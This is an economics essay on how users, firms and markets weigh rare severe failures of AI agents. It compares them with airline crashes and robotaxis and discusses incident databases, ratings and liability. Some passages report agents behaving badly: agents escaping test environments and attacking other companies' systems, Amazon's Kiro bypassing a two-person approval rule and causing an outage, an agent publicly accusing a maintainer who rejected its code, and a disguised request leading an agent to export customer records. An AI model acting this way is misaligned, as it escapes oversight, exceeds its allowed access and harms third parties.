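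People who trusted the agent more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust had no clear link to the amount. Expected savings predicted both, and each extra point on a five-point scale of expected savings went with a monthly price about 15% higher. Trust therefore seems to affect whether people buy an agent, but not how much they pay. If so, a company that buyers already trust might earn little extra by making its agent safer. This reading is tentative, because trust covers everyday competence as well as rare disasters, and nobody in the survey had to pay.

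### A simple model

The expected-loss rule multiplies the loss L by the true probability of failure. To predict what people will do, replace that probability with the one they act on. A user leaves the agent unattended when

B > (e + h) × L

where e is the probability the user infers from their own sessions and h is the amount added by failures they have recently heard about. Trouble-free sessions lower e. A news story raises h, which then falls as people forget the story. Both can be lower than the probability the user would state if asked, as the button experiments showed. The formula leaves out risk aversion and losses to other people.

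Take a million users who each run 500 sessions a year with an agent that fails severely once in a million sessions. Together they run 500 million sessions and suffer about 500 severe failures. Each user's chance of getting through the year without one is

(1 − 0.000001)^500 ≈ 99.95%

Word of mouth adds little to this experience. Someone who knows 100 other users has about a 5% chance of knowing one who had a failure that year. A news story, by contrast, can reach all one million users in a day.

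The numbers in this example are invented. Each failure costs $1 million, so the true expected loss is $1 a session. The benefit of leaving the agent unattended is spread evenly from $0 to $50 across sessions. Newcomers act as if the expected loss were $10, and experienced users act as if it were zero. A widely reported disaster adds $20 to everyone's perceived loss, and half of that fades within a year. The table shows the share of sessions that each kind of user, and a careful buyer who knows the true failure rate, would leave unattended.

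| Situation | Newcomers | Experienced users | Careful buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| Failure rate halves | 80% | 100% | 99% |
| Benefit doubles | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Just after a publicised disaster | 40% | 60% | 98% |
| One year later | 60% | 80% | 98% |

Halving the failure rate prevents 250 disasters a year, but the share of users who see none rises only from 99.95% to 99.975%. Almost no one will notice the improvement unless someone tells them. Everyone notices when the benefit doubles, but experienced users can't delegate more in response because they were already delegating everything.

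In this example, users are right to care more about usefulness than about the failure rate. Halving the failure rate is worth 50 cents a session, while doubling the benefit is worth $25 on average. Ignoring the risk costs experienced users about a cent a session, because they choose wrongly only when the benefit is below $1. Overreacting to the disaster costs them about $3.60 a session at first, in useful work they no longer hand over.

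The result changes if the agent is much worse. At one failure in 20,000 sessions, the expected loss is $50 a session, so no session is worth the risk. Yet 97.5% of users would still get through a year without a failure, and those who went by their own experience would keep delegating everything. With a million users, there would be 25,000 failures a year, which would presumably make the news. With 1,000 users, there would be 25, which might never be reported outside the companies involved. The model therefore suggests that neglect is most dangerous with little-known agents.

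News coverage depends more on the total number of disasters than on the rate per session. If a company halves its failure rate while its customers double their use, there are as many disasters to report as before. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) goes further, arguing that higher average reliability does not affect adoption as long as catastrophes remain plausible. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of coding agents, whose users have had plenty of reason to think a catastrophe plausible.

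### Predictions and what would refute them

The model predicts that people delegate more as they gain experience, because each uneventful session lowers e. The growth in auto-approve among Claude Code users fits this prediction. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That estimate adjusts for trust, so it may understate the effect if experience works by building trust.

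Both findings could also reflect the kind of person who uses agents a lot. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) found that students' use of an AI assistant varied far more between people than between tasks. A fair test would follow new users from their first session and keep those who quit in the results. The prediction would be wrong if, on similar tasks, the same people let the agent work unsupervised no more often after 500 uneventful sessions than after 50.

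After a publicised disaster, delegation to AI agents should dip and then recover, much as demand for flood insurance rises after a flood and then fades. The share of sessions that existing users leave unattended would test this better than subscription totals, because new customers can hide a dip among existing ones. The prediction fails if this share does not fall among users who heard about the disaster, or if it is still down several years later although the agent has not changed and nothing similar has happened since.

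Such a dip can be sensible if failures come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models an agent whose failures make further failures more likely for a while. In the simplest version of this kind of model, called a Hawkes process, the failure rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and μ is the background failure rate. Each earlier failure, at time tᵢ, raises the rate by α, and that increase fades at speed β. Under this model, a user should watch the agent closely just after a failure and gradually relax. The paper treats the clustering of failures as a hypothesis and applies it to successive steps of one project, so it gives more support for taking over when your own agent has just gone wrong than for reacting to a stranger's loss.

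People should also delegate irreversible and visible tasks last, since a mistake they cannot undo makes L larger. The students who objected when OpenClaw sent an email without a preview fit this prediction, but a study by Dizon and colleagues supports it less. They gave 50 students an assistant on a website for managing posts and user accounts, and the students delegated deletions about as readily as harmless tasks such as looking up a user. However, the researchers had built the site for the experiment, so a wrong deletion would have had no consequences for the students. Half the students were also told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, which would make any difference between tasks harder to detect.

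Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were most willing to automate travel and communication, which can involve payments and messages to other people. Some wanted to approve an appointment before the agent confirmed it. But when people described how the AI should do a task, they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule its work in only 8.8% of usable answers. Others may have wanted that right without thinking to mention it.

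Pochampally and colleagues propose a better experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately while keeping the stakes the same. Participants should use their own accounts and data. If they handed over permanent deletions and outgoing messages as early as equally valuable searches, the prediction would be wrong.

Shahidi and colleagues' forecast seems to contradict this. They expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already use human agents or large matching platforms, including property and job search, where the stakes are high. Both forecasts could be right if AI agents find houses but buyers still sign the contracts themselves. The economists also expect adoption to depend on how complicated the user's preferences are. A home seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and an agent that slightly misunderstands any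 of them could choose the wrong house.

Finally, as agents become more reliable, users will probably give them more autonomy, which would offset some of the reduction in risk. If the failure rate halves, a careful buyer can let the agent access data worth twice as much for the same expected loss. Users who cannot observe the rate of severe failures may also give an agent more autonomy when they see it make fewer everyday mistakes. This is not necessarily an error, because the extra autonomy may bring extra benefits.

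A company could test this prediction by giving a more reliable version of its agent to randomly chosen users first. The prediction is wrong if those users supervise the new version as closely as other users supervise the old one, and don't give it longer tasks or wider access.

### How agents differ from cars

Driver assistance has the longest record of people buying a product of this kind, but several differences limit what can be inferred from it about agents. Nobody can reverse a fatal crash, but a developer with a separate backup can often restore a deleted database. After a publicised deletion, users can make backups, restrict the agent's access and keep using it. Demand for agents may therefore fall less than the danger suggests, and safety may still improve. However, backups do not help with a leaked file or a message that someone has already read.

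Agents also rarely put their users in physical danger. They should therefore arouse less dread than cars, and a news story about an agent may frighten fewer people. But users also have less reason to take precautions when they aren't in physical danger, especially if the data at risk belongs to someone else. An agent that controlled machinery or medication would be more like a car in both respects.

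Past experience also goes out of date faster with an agent that changes often. If a user has had n trouble-free sessions, the highest failure rate consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. Suppose the company replaces the model every three months. A user who runs 500 sessions a year gets 125 with each version, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 40. Earlier sessions remain informative if the new version resembles the old one, but the user cannot easily tell whether it does. The seller is better placed. In the worked case it would have about ten severe failures a week to learn from, provided it found out about them. Tesla updates FSD too, so this difference is one of degree.

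Drivers nearly always notice a crash, but an agent may expose a file or corrupt a few records without anyone finding out. If users notice only half of an agent's severe failures, both their own experience and the news will understate the danger. Delegation to agents could then keep growing for longer than use of an equally risky car would.

A faulty update could also make an agent fail for many users at once. If all 500 failures in the worked case happened on the same day, the yearly average would not change, but the event would be much more likely to make the news than 500 scattered losses. Demand should therefore be steadier for long periods and fall more sharply after such an event.

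### How companies decide

A company can judge rare risks better than one developer because it sees more sessions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. Human review adds to the cost of controls and reduces the time saved. The remaining risk can be large because agent providers often refuse liability for the wider losses that follow from a failure.

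The people who decide whether to use agents may not face that calculation themselves. If a manager orders 100 developers to use agents, each developer runs 500 sessions a year, and one session in a million fails severely, there is about a 90% chance of no severe failure within two years. A manager who expects to change jobs by then would probably leave before any severe failure, with credit for the time saved, and so might approve an agent that the company should reject. A security officer may have the opposite incentive and veto an agent that the company should use, because a breach would bring blame while faster software development would bring little credit.

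Responsibility can be unclear even after a failure. In *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), Chandhu Nair, a senior vice president at the retailer Lowe's, says of finding who is responsible, "It's hard to trace that back". If managers expect the same difficulty, the prospect of blame will do little to restrain them.

Competition gives companies another reason to adopt. Let W be what a company would lose by waiting while its rivals use agents. It then adopts when

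B + W > premium + controls + remaining risk

W rises as rivals adopt agents, even if the agents become no safer. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar trap in job applications. AI makes tailored applications so easy to produce that employers are flooded with them, but an applicant who sends fewer may fall behind. Some of W is also a transfer between companies, since the sales that one loses go to another. Companies in an industry could therefore adopt agents faster than they would if they decided together.

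Large companies are adopting agents fastest. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of survey respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit remained about 37%.

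Companies' fear of falling behind could explain why adoption has risen without a wider effect on profit. So could a delay before the benefits show up in profits, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The profit question covered all AI, so the answers are weak evidence about agents in particular.

These respondents probably work for unusually keen adopters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, found that only 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share using agents must have been lower. The figure for all AI rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use it more.

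Companies often give their agents only simple work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large organisations by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. This fits the prediction that companies will hand over risky tasks last, although agents are also best at simple tasks.

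Many companies also lack the means to manage agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Gerut reports that Dev Rishi of Rubrik, after meeting executives from 180 companies, called security and governance the main obstacle to wider use. Rubrik sells security products, so it benefits from that diagnosis. Disappointing results can also make companies more cautious. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other early adopters learned to make fewer, more targeted deployments and to measure outcomes rigorously.

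Banks are the clearest example of companies reacting to someone else's failure. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks then separated their own agents from critical systems and restricted the agents' login credentials. According to one source, banks also limited how long agents could work and made backup plans in case they had to shut one down.

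Like a careful buyer's precautions, these measures mostly reduce L. The reaction may also have reduced use itself, since one source told Reuters that the incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models. The evidence comes from a few unnamed people, but the reaction is reasonable because the incident revealed a kind of failure that banks may not have planned for. It therefore gave them more new information than another flood gives a homeowner.

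Banks can also restrict what their customers delegate. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reports that major American banks are keeping outside agents out of customer accounts. Someone willing to let an agent pay their bills may therefore be unable to do so. If payments are among the last tasks people delegate, the banks' rules could be the reason, so a test of users' own caution would have to exclude cases where a bank blocks the agent.

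Companies will probably stay cautious longer than individuals. A developer relaxes as a news story fades from memory, but the limits a bank has built into its access controls stay until someone removes them, and whoever does so risks being blamed for the next incident. This forecast would be wrong if banks loosened these limits within a year without new evidence that agents had become safer.

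## When buyers punish a seller for rare failures, and when they cannot

An AI company that tests its agent less thoroughly saves money immediately, but its customers may not notice the difference for years. Market discipline restrains the company only if it expects to lose more from customers' reactions than it saves. When failures are rare, the expected loss depends on whether customers can tell that the agent has become less safe, whether they blame the right company, and how long they remember a failure.

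### Why a seller might keep its promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would supply good quality even if no court could make it do so. Suppose customers cannot check quality before they buy. A seller can earn an honest profit of H every year. Or it can secretly supply something cheaper and earn a larger profit C for one year, after which every customer leaves for good. If the interest rate is i, honesty pays when

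H / i > C / (1 + i)

The left side is the present value of earning H every year forever, and the right side is the present value of receiving C once, a year from now. At an interest rate of 5%, the seller stays honest as long as C is less than 21 times H.

The condition fails if H is zero, which happens when competition pushes the price down to the cost of making a good product. A seller then has no future profit to lose by cheating, so it will always cheat. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay more than cost for quality they cannot check, a premium they compare to "protection money". Sellers then compete by spending this premium on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as advertising, and these investments act as collateral.

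A company that expects to close soon also has less to lose than a growing one. Some evidence for this comes from airlines. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes a study by Rose of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When profitability fell from average to one standard deviation below average, the accident rate was 7.5% higher. The link held only for small and medium-sized airlines, and a Canadian study found the opposite for small ones when it used the same measure of profit.

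### What happens to the penalty when failures are rare

Klein and Leffler assume that if a seller cheats one customer, all the others know by the next period and never forget. This is nearly true of a restaurant whose food suddenly gets worse. But an AI company's customers cannot see that it has cut its testing. They see only the failures that follow, if those become public. To allow for this, let G be what the company saves each year by cutting its testing. The cut is a bad idea for the company if

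G < F × a × V

where F is the number of extra failures a year that become public, a is the share of these that customers blame on the company, and V is the profit it loses, now and later, for each failure they blame on it.

Suppose the company earns a profit of $100 million a year and would save $10 million by testing less. If every buyer found out immediately and left for good, it would lose future profits worth $2 billion at an interest rate of 5%, so it would keep testing. The table shows some less favourable cases at the same interest rate.

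| How customers react | F | a | V | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth leave for good after each failure they blame on the company | 0.5 | 0.5 | $200 million | $50 million |
| The same, but an extra failure becomes public only once in 25 years | 0.04 | 0.5 | $200 million | $4 million |
| The same as the first row, but they blame the company for one failure in 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $200 million | $5 million |
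| The same as the first row, but they return after three months | 0.5 | 0.5 | $2.5 million | $0.6 million |

Only the first penalty exceeds the $10 million saving. Rarity reduces F, confusion about causes reduces a, and forgetting reduces V. Because the formula multiplies the three terms, a drop in any one of them can remove the incentive even if the other two stay the same.

Blame is particularly hard to assign with agents. When PocketOS lost its database, a customer could have blamed Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS itself. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Someone could reasonably blame either the agent or the people who gave it that access. If customers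 can't tell which company is at fault, they may trust the whole industry less, and the careless company then bears only part of the loss.

A seller may also become less safe without meaning to. Savage notes that the link between training or maintenance and crashes is unclear even to safety professionals, so an airline manager asked to cut costs has trouble proving that a particular cut is dangerous. An AI company's safety team could have the same trouble justifying another month of testing.

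### What sellers supply when buyers misjudge the risk

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1977 that sellers may supply too little safety even if they never deceive anyone. A simple version of his argument uses the expected-loss rule. Suppose a seller can reduce the failure rate p by spending more, so that each session costs k(p) to provide. Customers believe the rate is q(p), which may differ from p, and will pay up to B − q(p) × L for a session. The seller does best by reducing p until

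−k′(p) = q′(p) × L

The left side is the cost of a small further reduction in the failure rate, and the right side is how much more customers would pay for it. If customers judged the rate correctly, q′(p) would be 1, and the seller would make every improvement worth its cost. If they notice only a quarter of any improvement, q′(p) is 0.25.

Suppose an agent destroys $20,000 worth of data once in 10,000 sessions. Halving that rate would save customers an average of $1 a session. If the improvement costs the seller 60 cents a session, it is worth making. But customers who notice only a quarter of the improvement will pay only 25 cents more, so the seller would lose 35 cents a session.

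Customers' fear doesn't always make a product safer. Someone who believes that every agent fails once in 1,000 sessions, whatever its maker does, will pay less for all agents and nothing extra for the safest. Savage uses this reasoning to explain Spence's result that a monopoly airline may provide too little safety when passengers overestimate the danger of flying. The result depends on how customers' beliefs respond to improvements. If they instead always thought the failure rate was twice its true value, they would overpay for each improvement, and the seller would make the agent safer than it should be.

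Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980) argue in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising* that a seller often has no reason to correct customers who think its product is more reliable than it is, because the truth would force it to cut its price or offer a better warranty. They find that even in a competitive market, misleading advertising can be profitable, while truthful advertising about reliability is not. They mention the Firestone 500 tyre and the Ford Pinto car as cases where sellers kept quiet about known problems.

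Scheffman and Appelbaum's result is too pessimistic for some sellers of agents. In their model, customers who underestimate a product's reliability can buy a warranty that pays more than they would lose if the product fails, so they are content with their mistake. If no such warranty exists, a seller whose agent is safer than people think could gain by proving it. They also leave out reputation, which they acknowledge would make deception less attractive.

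### How much use it takes to compare two agents

One customer cannot run an agent enough times to prove that it is safe. A run of n sessions without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, so showing that an agent fails less than once in a million sessions takes three million sessions without a failure. A customer who runs 500 sessions a year would need 6,000 years. Even an agent that fails once in two million sessions on average has only a 22% chance of completing three million without a failure.

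Comparing two agents is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small failure rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many sessions with each agent:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one agent fails once in a million sessions and the other twice, n is about 23.5 million. The researcher would then expect around 24 failures from the first agent and 47 from the second.

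| Who is counting | Sessions a year | Time to reach 3 million sessions | Time to reach 23.5 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 500 | 6,000 years | 47,000 years |
| A company with 1,000 developers | 1.25 million | 2.4 years | 19 years |
| A seller with a million users | 500 million | 2 days | 17 days |

Even the company with 1,000 developers would need to use each agent for 19 years, and both agents would have changed many times by then. The seller could have an answer in under three weeks if its customers reported their losses.

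Customers can judge an agent's ordinary mistakes much more easily than its risk of rare disasters. If one agent spoils 10% of sessions and another 20%, about 200 sessions with each are enough to show the difference. News reports are little help in judging the risk of rare disasters, because they describe failures without giving the total number of sessions.

### How passengers and investors respond to plane crashes

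Airlines are a good test because crashes are rare, widely publicised and carefully investigated. Savage cites Arnold Barnett's finding that, from 2000 to 2007, a passenger's risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from traditional first-world countries, 1 in 2 million on those from newly industrialised countries and 1 in 800,000 on those from the rest of the developing world. Even with eight years of data, Barnett found no statistically significant differences between countries within each group. A traveller could use these figures to avoid a more dangerous group of airlines, but not to choose between two in the same group.

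Savage thinks this is why mainstream airlines rarely compete on safety. An airline that spent more on safety could not persuade passengers to pay extra for it. One that became careless might go several years without visibly more crashes, and could charge normal fares in the meantime. Airlines also avoid advertising their safety because the ads could remind people that planes crash and reduce demand for every airline.

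Passengers react to crashes, but not for long. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared bookings after US crashes with the number expected without a crash. It found little or no effect before the government deregulated airlines in 1978 and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage puts the paper's estimate of the loss at 10% to 15% of one month's demand. A study of crashes in Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 found a larger response: the airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months. Demand for its competitors also fell by 5% for a time.

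Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines' market value also fell after a crash, but by very little compared with the total harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average fall as $4.5 million. Even if tripled to allow for inflation, that is less than the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation now values one statistical life, and a single crash can kill more than a hundred people. Insurers pay most of the direct costs of an accident, so lost demand is one of the few costs an airline cannot insure against.

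Investors seem to consider who was responsible. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes by whether the airline was at fault, and found that share prices fell significantly only when it was. An average over all crashes therefore understates the penalty for carelessness. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, instead attribute the large movements in share prices after accidents to short-term investing in airline stocks, and conclude that these movements give airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

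Aircraft manufacturers can lose more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Lawsuits and regulation probably account for some of this loss, but Chalk thinks they don't account for all of it. A structural fault can affect every aircraft of the same model, so buyers learn more about a manufacturer's future products from one such crash than passengers learn about an airline from a pilot's mistake. The buyers are also better placed to investigate, because they are airlines and can afford engineers to study what went wrong.

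### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic flight-control feature relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the feature out of the pilots' handbook. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) explains that the US regulator did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second.

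Many people later said they would avoid the 737 MAX. Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 MAX When It Returns* describes a survey in which only 14% said they would definitely fly on one within six months of its return, and more than two in five said they would pay more or accept a less convenient flight to avoid it. The firm behind the survey expected fewer to actually do so. Reuters' *Fears of flying Boeing's 737 MAX won't get in way of price-conscious travellers* reports a poll in which people said they mainly considered the ticket price, though the travel website KAYAK saw significant use of a new filter for aircraft models.

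Bookings are better evidence of whether travellers avoid an aircraft than their stated intentions are. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2020) examined bookings on one American Airlines route and one Air Canada route and found no statistically significant sign that travellers had avoided the aircraft. The evidence is limited because data from two routes could easily miss a small effect, and the study came out before the aircraft returned to service.

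Passengers can punish an airline when they connect it with an accident. In 2018 an engine on a Southwest flight exploded and killed a passenger, the only such death in the airline's history. Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue as a result (INFORMS, 2020). This was less than half a percent of its revenue for the year, and some of the loss may have come from Southwest suspending its advertising after the accident.

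Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that Boeing lost $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion indirectly from 1,200 cancelled orders. The cancellations are weak evidence that airlines were punishing Boeing. The grounding had stopped them from using the aircraft, and by 2020 the pandemic had removed most of their passengers, so many would have wanted fewer planes anyway. Regulators also acted before customers had much chance to, so the size of Boeing's losses is a poor guide to what customers would have done alone.

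Some of the cost also fell on passengers, who were not at fault. Divakaruni and Navarro estimate that Southwest, which operated two-thirds of US MAX flights, raised fares on the affected routes by 1.7%, or about $4, because it was short of aircraft.

### Who ended Cruise's robotaxi service

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service across the United States.

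Customers had only three weeks to respond before the service stopped, and for most of that time the public did not know about the dragging. Cruise resumed some driving in 2024 with human supervisors in the cars, but in December GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Regulators therefore stopped the service, and GM, the parent company, ended it. Customers may have mattered indirectly, because GM doubted it could win enough of them from competitors. But they had not turned against robotaxis in general. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 that October, although partly because Waymo was opening its service to more people.

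Cruise was penalized more severely after one widely reported injury than a careless airline would be. Its fines were small, including $1.5 million from NHTSA for incomplete crash reports, but it also lost permission to operate. A regulator can withdraw permission without waiting for millions of customers to notice a problem. Sellers of general-purpose AI agents don't need a permit for each city or customer, so a single failure is less likely to stop their sales.

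### Pooling reports of agents' failures

If customers reported their losses to a common database, each could learn from millions of sessions. Two public databases already collect reports of harm from AI. Wang and colleagues report that in June 2026 the AIAAIC repository had 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. They found 695 incidents in these databases that involved failures between agents and the people using or encountering them.

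The databases probably miss many of the incidents that reach the news. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in their titles and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If incidents entered the two databases independently, this overlap would imply about 53 in total (20 × 16 / 6), of which the databases had recorded 30. The real number is probably higher, because a famous incident is more likely to appear in both. Both databases also depend on public reports, so they omit losses that companies keep quiet about.

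The records also lack much of what a buyer would need. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely state consistently whether an agent needed approval, whether it was working in the background or what it was allowed to do. Without those details, a developer can't tell whether a container or a stricter setting would have prevented the loss. The databases don't record how many sessions each agent completed either, so a popular agent will look dangerous because more people use it. NHTSA's crash reports likewise omit mileage.

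Compulsory reporting fills only part of this gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A company whose agent deleted a customer's database would not normally have to report the deletion.

The most useful addition would be an independently audited count of severe failures and sessions for each version of an agent. Sellers already know the number of sessions, but they know less about failures because customers may not notice a loss or may blame themselves. A seller that looked harder for failures would also appear worse than one that didn't look, so the auditor would have to make sure that all sellers searched in the same way.

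### Testing and rating agents before they fail

Independent testers can put an agent in a dangerous situation in every trial, just as laboratories crash cars on purpose, instead of waiting for a rare failure to happen. Suppose such a situation arises once in 10,000 ordinary sessions, and one agent then destroys data 1% of the time and another 2%. Their overall failure rates are one and two in a million. Telling the agents apart would take 23.5 million ordinary sessions with each, but only about 2,300 trials of the dangerous situation.

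Testers can use this method to find out which agent handles a known danger better, but they can't calculate an overall failure rate unless they also know how often the danger arises. The method also misses dangers that nobody thought to include. For example, the PocketOS deletion began when an agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, and a tester might not have considered that problem dangerous.

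Researchers have built many such tests, including ones Wang and colleagues mention that measure whether agents follow harmful instructions, resist hidden commands and misuse tools. But these tests measure whether the model behaved safely while holding fixed what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, and whether the result could be undone. The same model can therefore get the same score in two products even if one keeps separate backups and the other lets a single command erase everything.

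The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades AI companies on their safety practices. Buyers might use these grades to avoid a notoriously careless company, but they can't use them to work out which of two agents is more likely to delete their files. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, in which academic researchers documented 30 agents, found that most developers published little about safety.

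A good rating of agents would cover the whole product, including default permissions, backups and approval settings, and testers would repeat it after each major update. Customers could then punish a seller before a disaster happened, so the penalty would no longer depend on how rare or memorable disasters were. The rating should also state how much an agent's score changes the expected loss, because many people treat a small probability as zero.

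Large customers would probably use such ratings most. A company that buys agents for 1,000 developers has the resources to study the ratings, and can refuse to buy from a seller that will not disclose its failures and session counts. If the seller responded by adding backups and stricter controls, individual developers would benefit too, unless it sold those improvements only to large companies.

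## Losses that fall on other people or exceed what anyone can pay

A company that chooses an agent by its safety rating is protecting itself. It has little reason to pay extra for safety that benefits only strangers, so harm to third parties can persist even when ratings are accurate and buyers fully understand the risk.

### What a fully informed user would do

Suppose leaving an agent unattended saves a developer $30 a session but creates an expected loss of $2 to the developer and $60 to other people. A developer who knows these figures still gains $28 on average by leaving the agent unattended, although the developer and the other people together lose $32 on average.

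Suppose the developer could prevent 90% of all these losses with a safeguard that costs $5 a session, such as giving the agent a restricted copy of the data.

| The developer's choice | Developer's gain | Other people's expected loss | Result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Use it without the safeguard | $28.00 | $60 | $32.00 loss |
| Use it with the safeguard | $24.80 | $6 | $18.80 gain |

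The last option is best for everyone as a group. But the safeguard saves the developer only $1.80, so a developer who considers only their own interests will skip it. If they had to pay for the whole loss, they would keep using the agent and add the safeguard.

The people at risk could also pay for the safeguard themselves. It is worth $54 a session to them, and the developer would accept anything above $3.20. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that bargains like this would solve the problem if bargaining cost nothing. A hospital can bargain at little cost by writing into a contractor's agreement that no agent may touch live patient records. Its patients cannot bargain this way because they would have to discover that the agent exists, estimate how often it fails and organise thousands of other patients.

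### Agents that harm people who never used them

In the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the person who delegated a task, the person harmed and the person who had to repair the damage were often different people. One agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Another agent submitted code to a project, and the volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

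Agents run by businesses can harm many more people at once. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone disguised the request as routine administration. The outage that Wang and colleagues attribute to Amazon's Kiro agent cut off people who had never interacted with Kiro. It was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

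These cases show that agents can harm outsiders, but not how often. The researchers' search also missed some incidents. They checked 280 of the 2,775 database records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies about 230 among all 2,775. The databases probably omit third-party harm more often than other kinds, because someone who never used an agent may not know that one caused their loss.

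Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their agents left test environments and attacked real companies' systems without direct human instruction. These incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so even cautious buyers could not have prevented them. Nobody has reported damage from them.

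### The verdict against Tesla

Courts have had to decide who pays when driver assistance contributes to a stranger's death. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla on Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside a parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

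The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, so the final amount could still change.

The punitive damages are the most disputed part. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Economists justify punitive damages differently, on the grounds that injurers often escape payment. A company that pays for only one in five of the harms it causes needs to pay five times the harm in that one case to have the right incentive.

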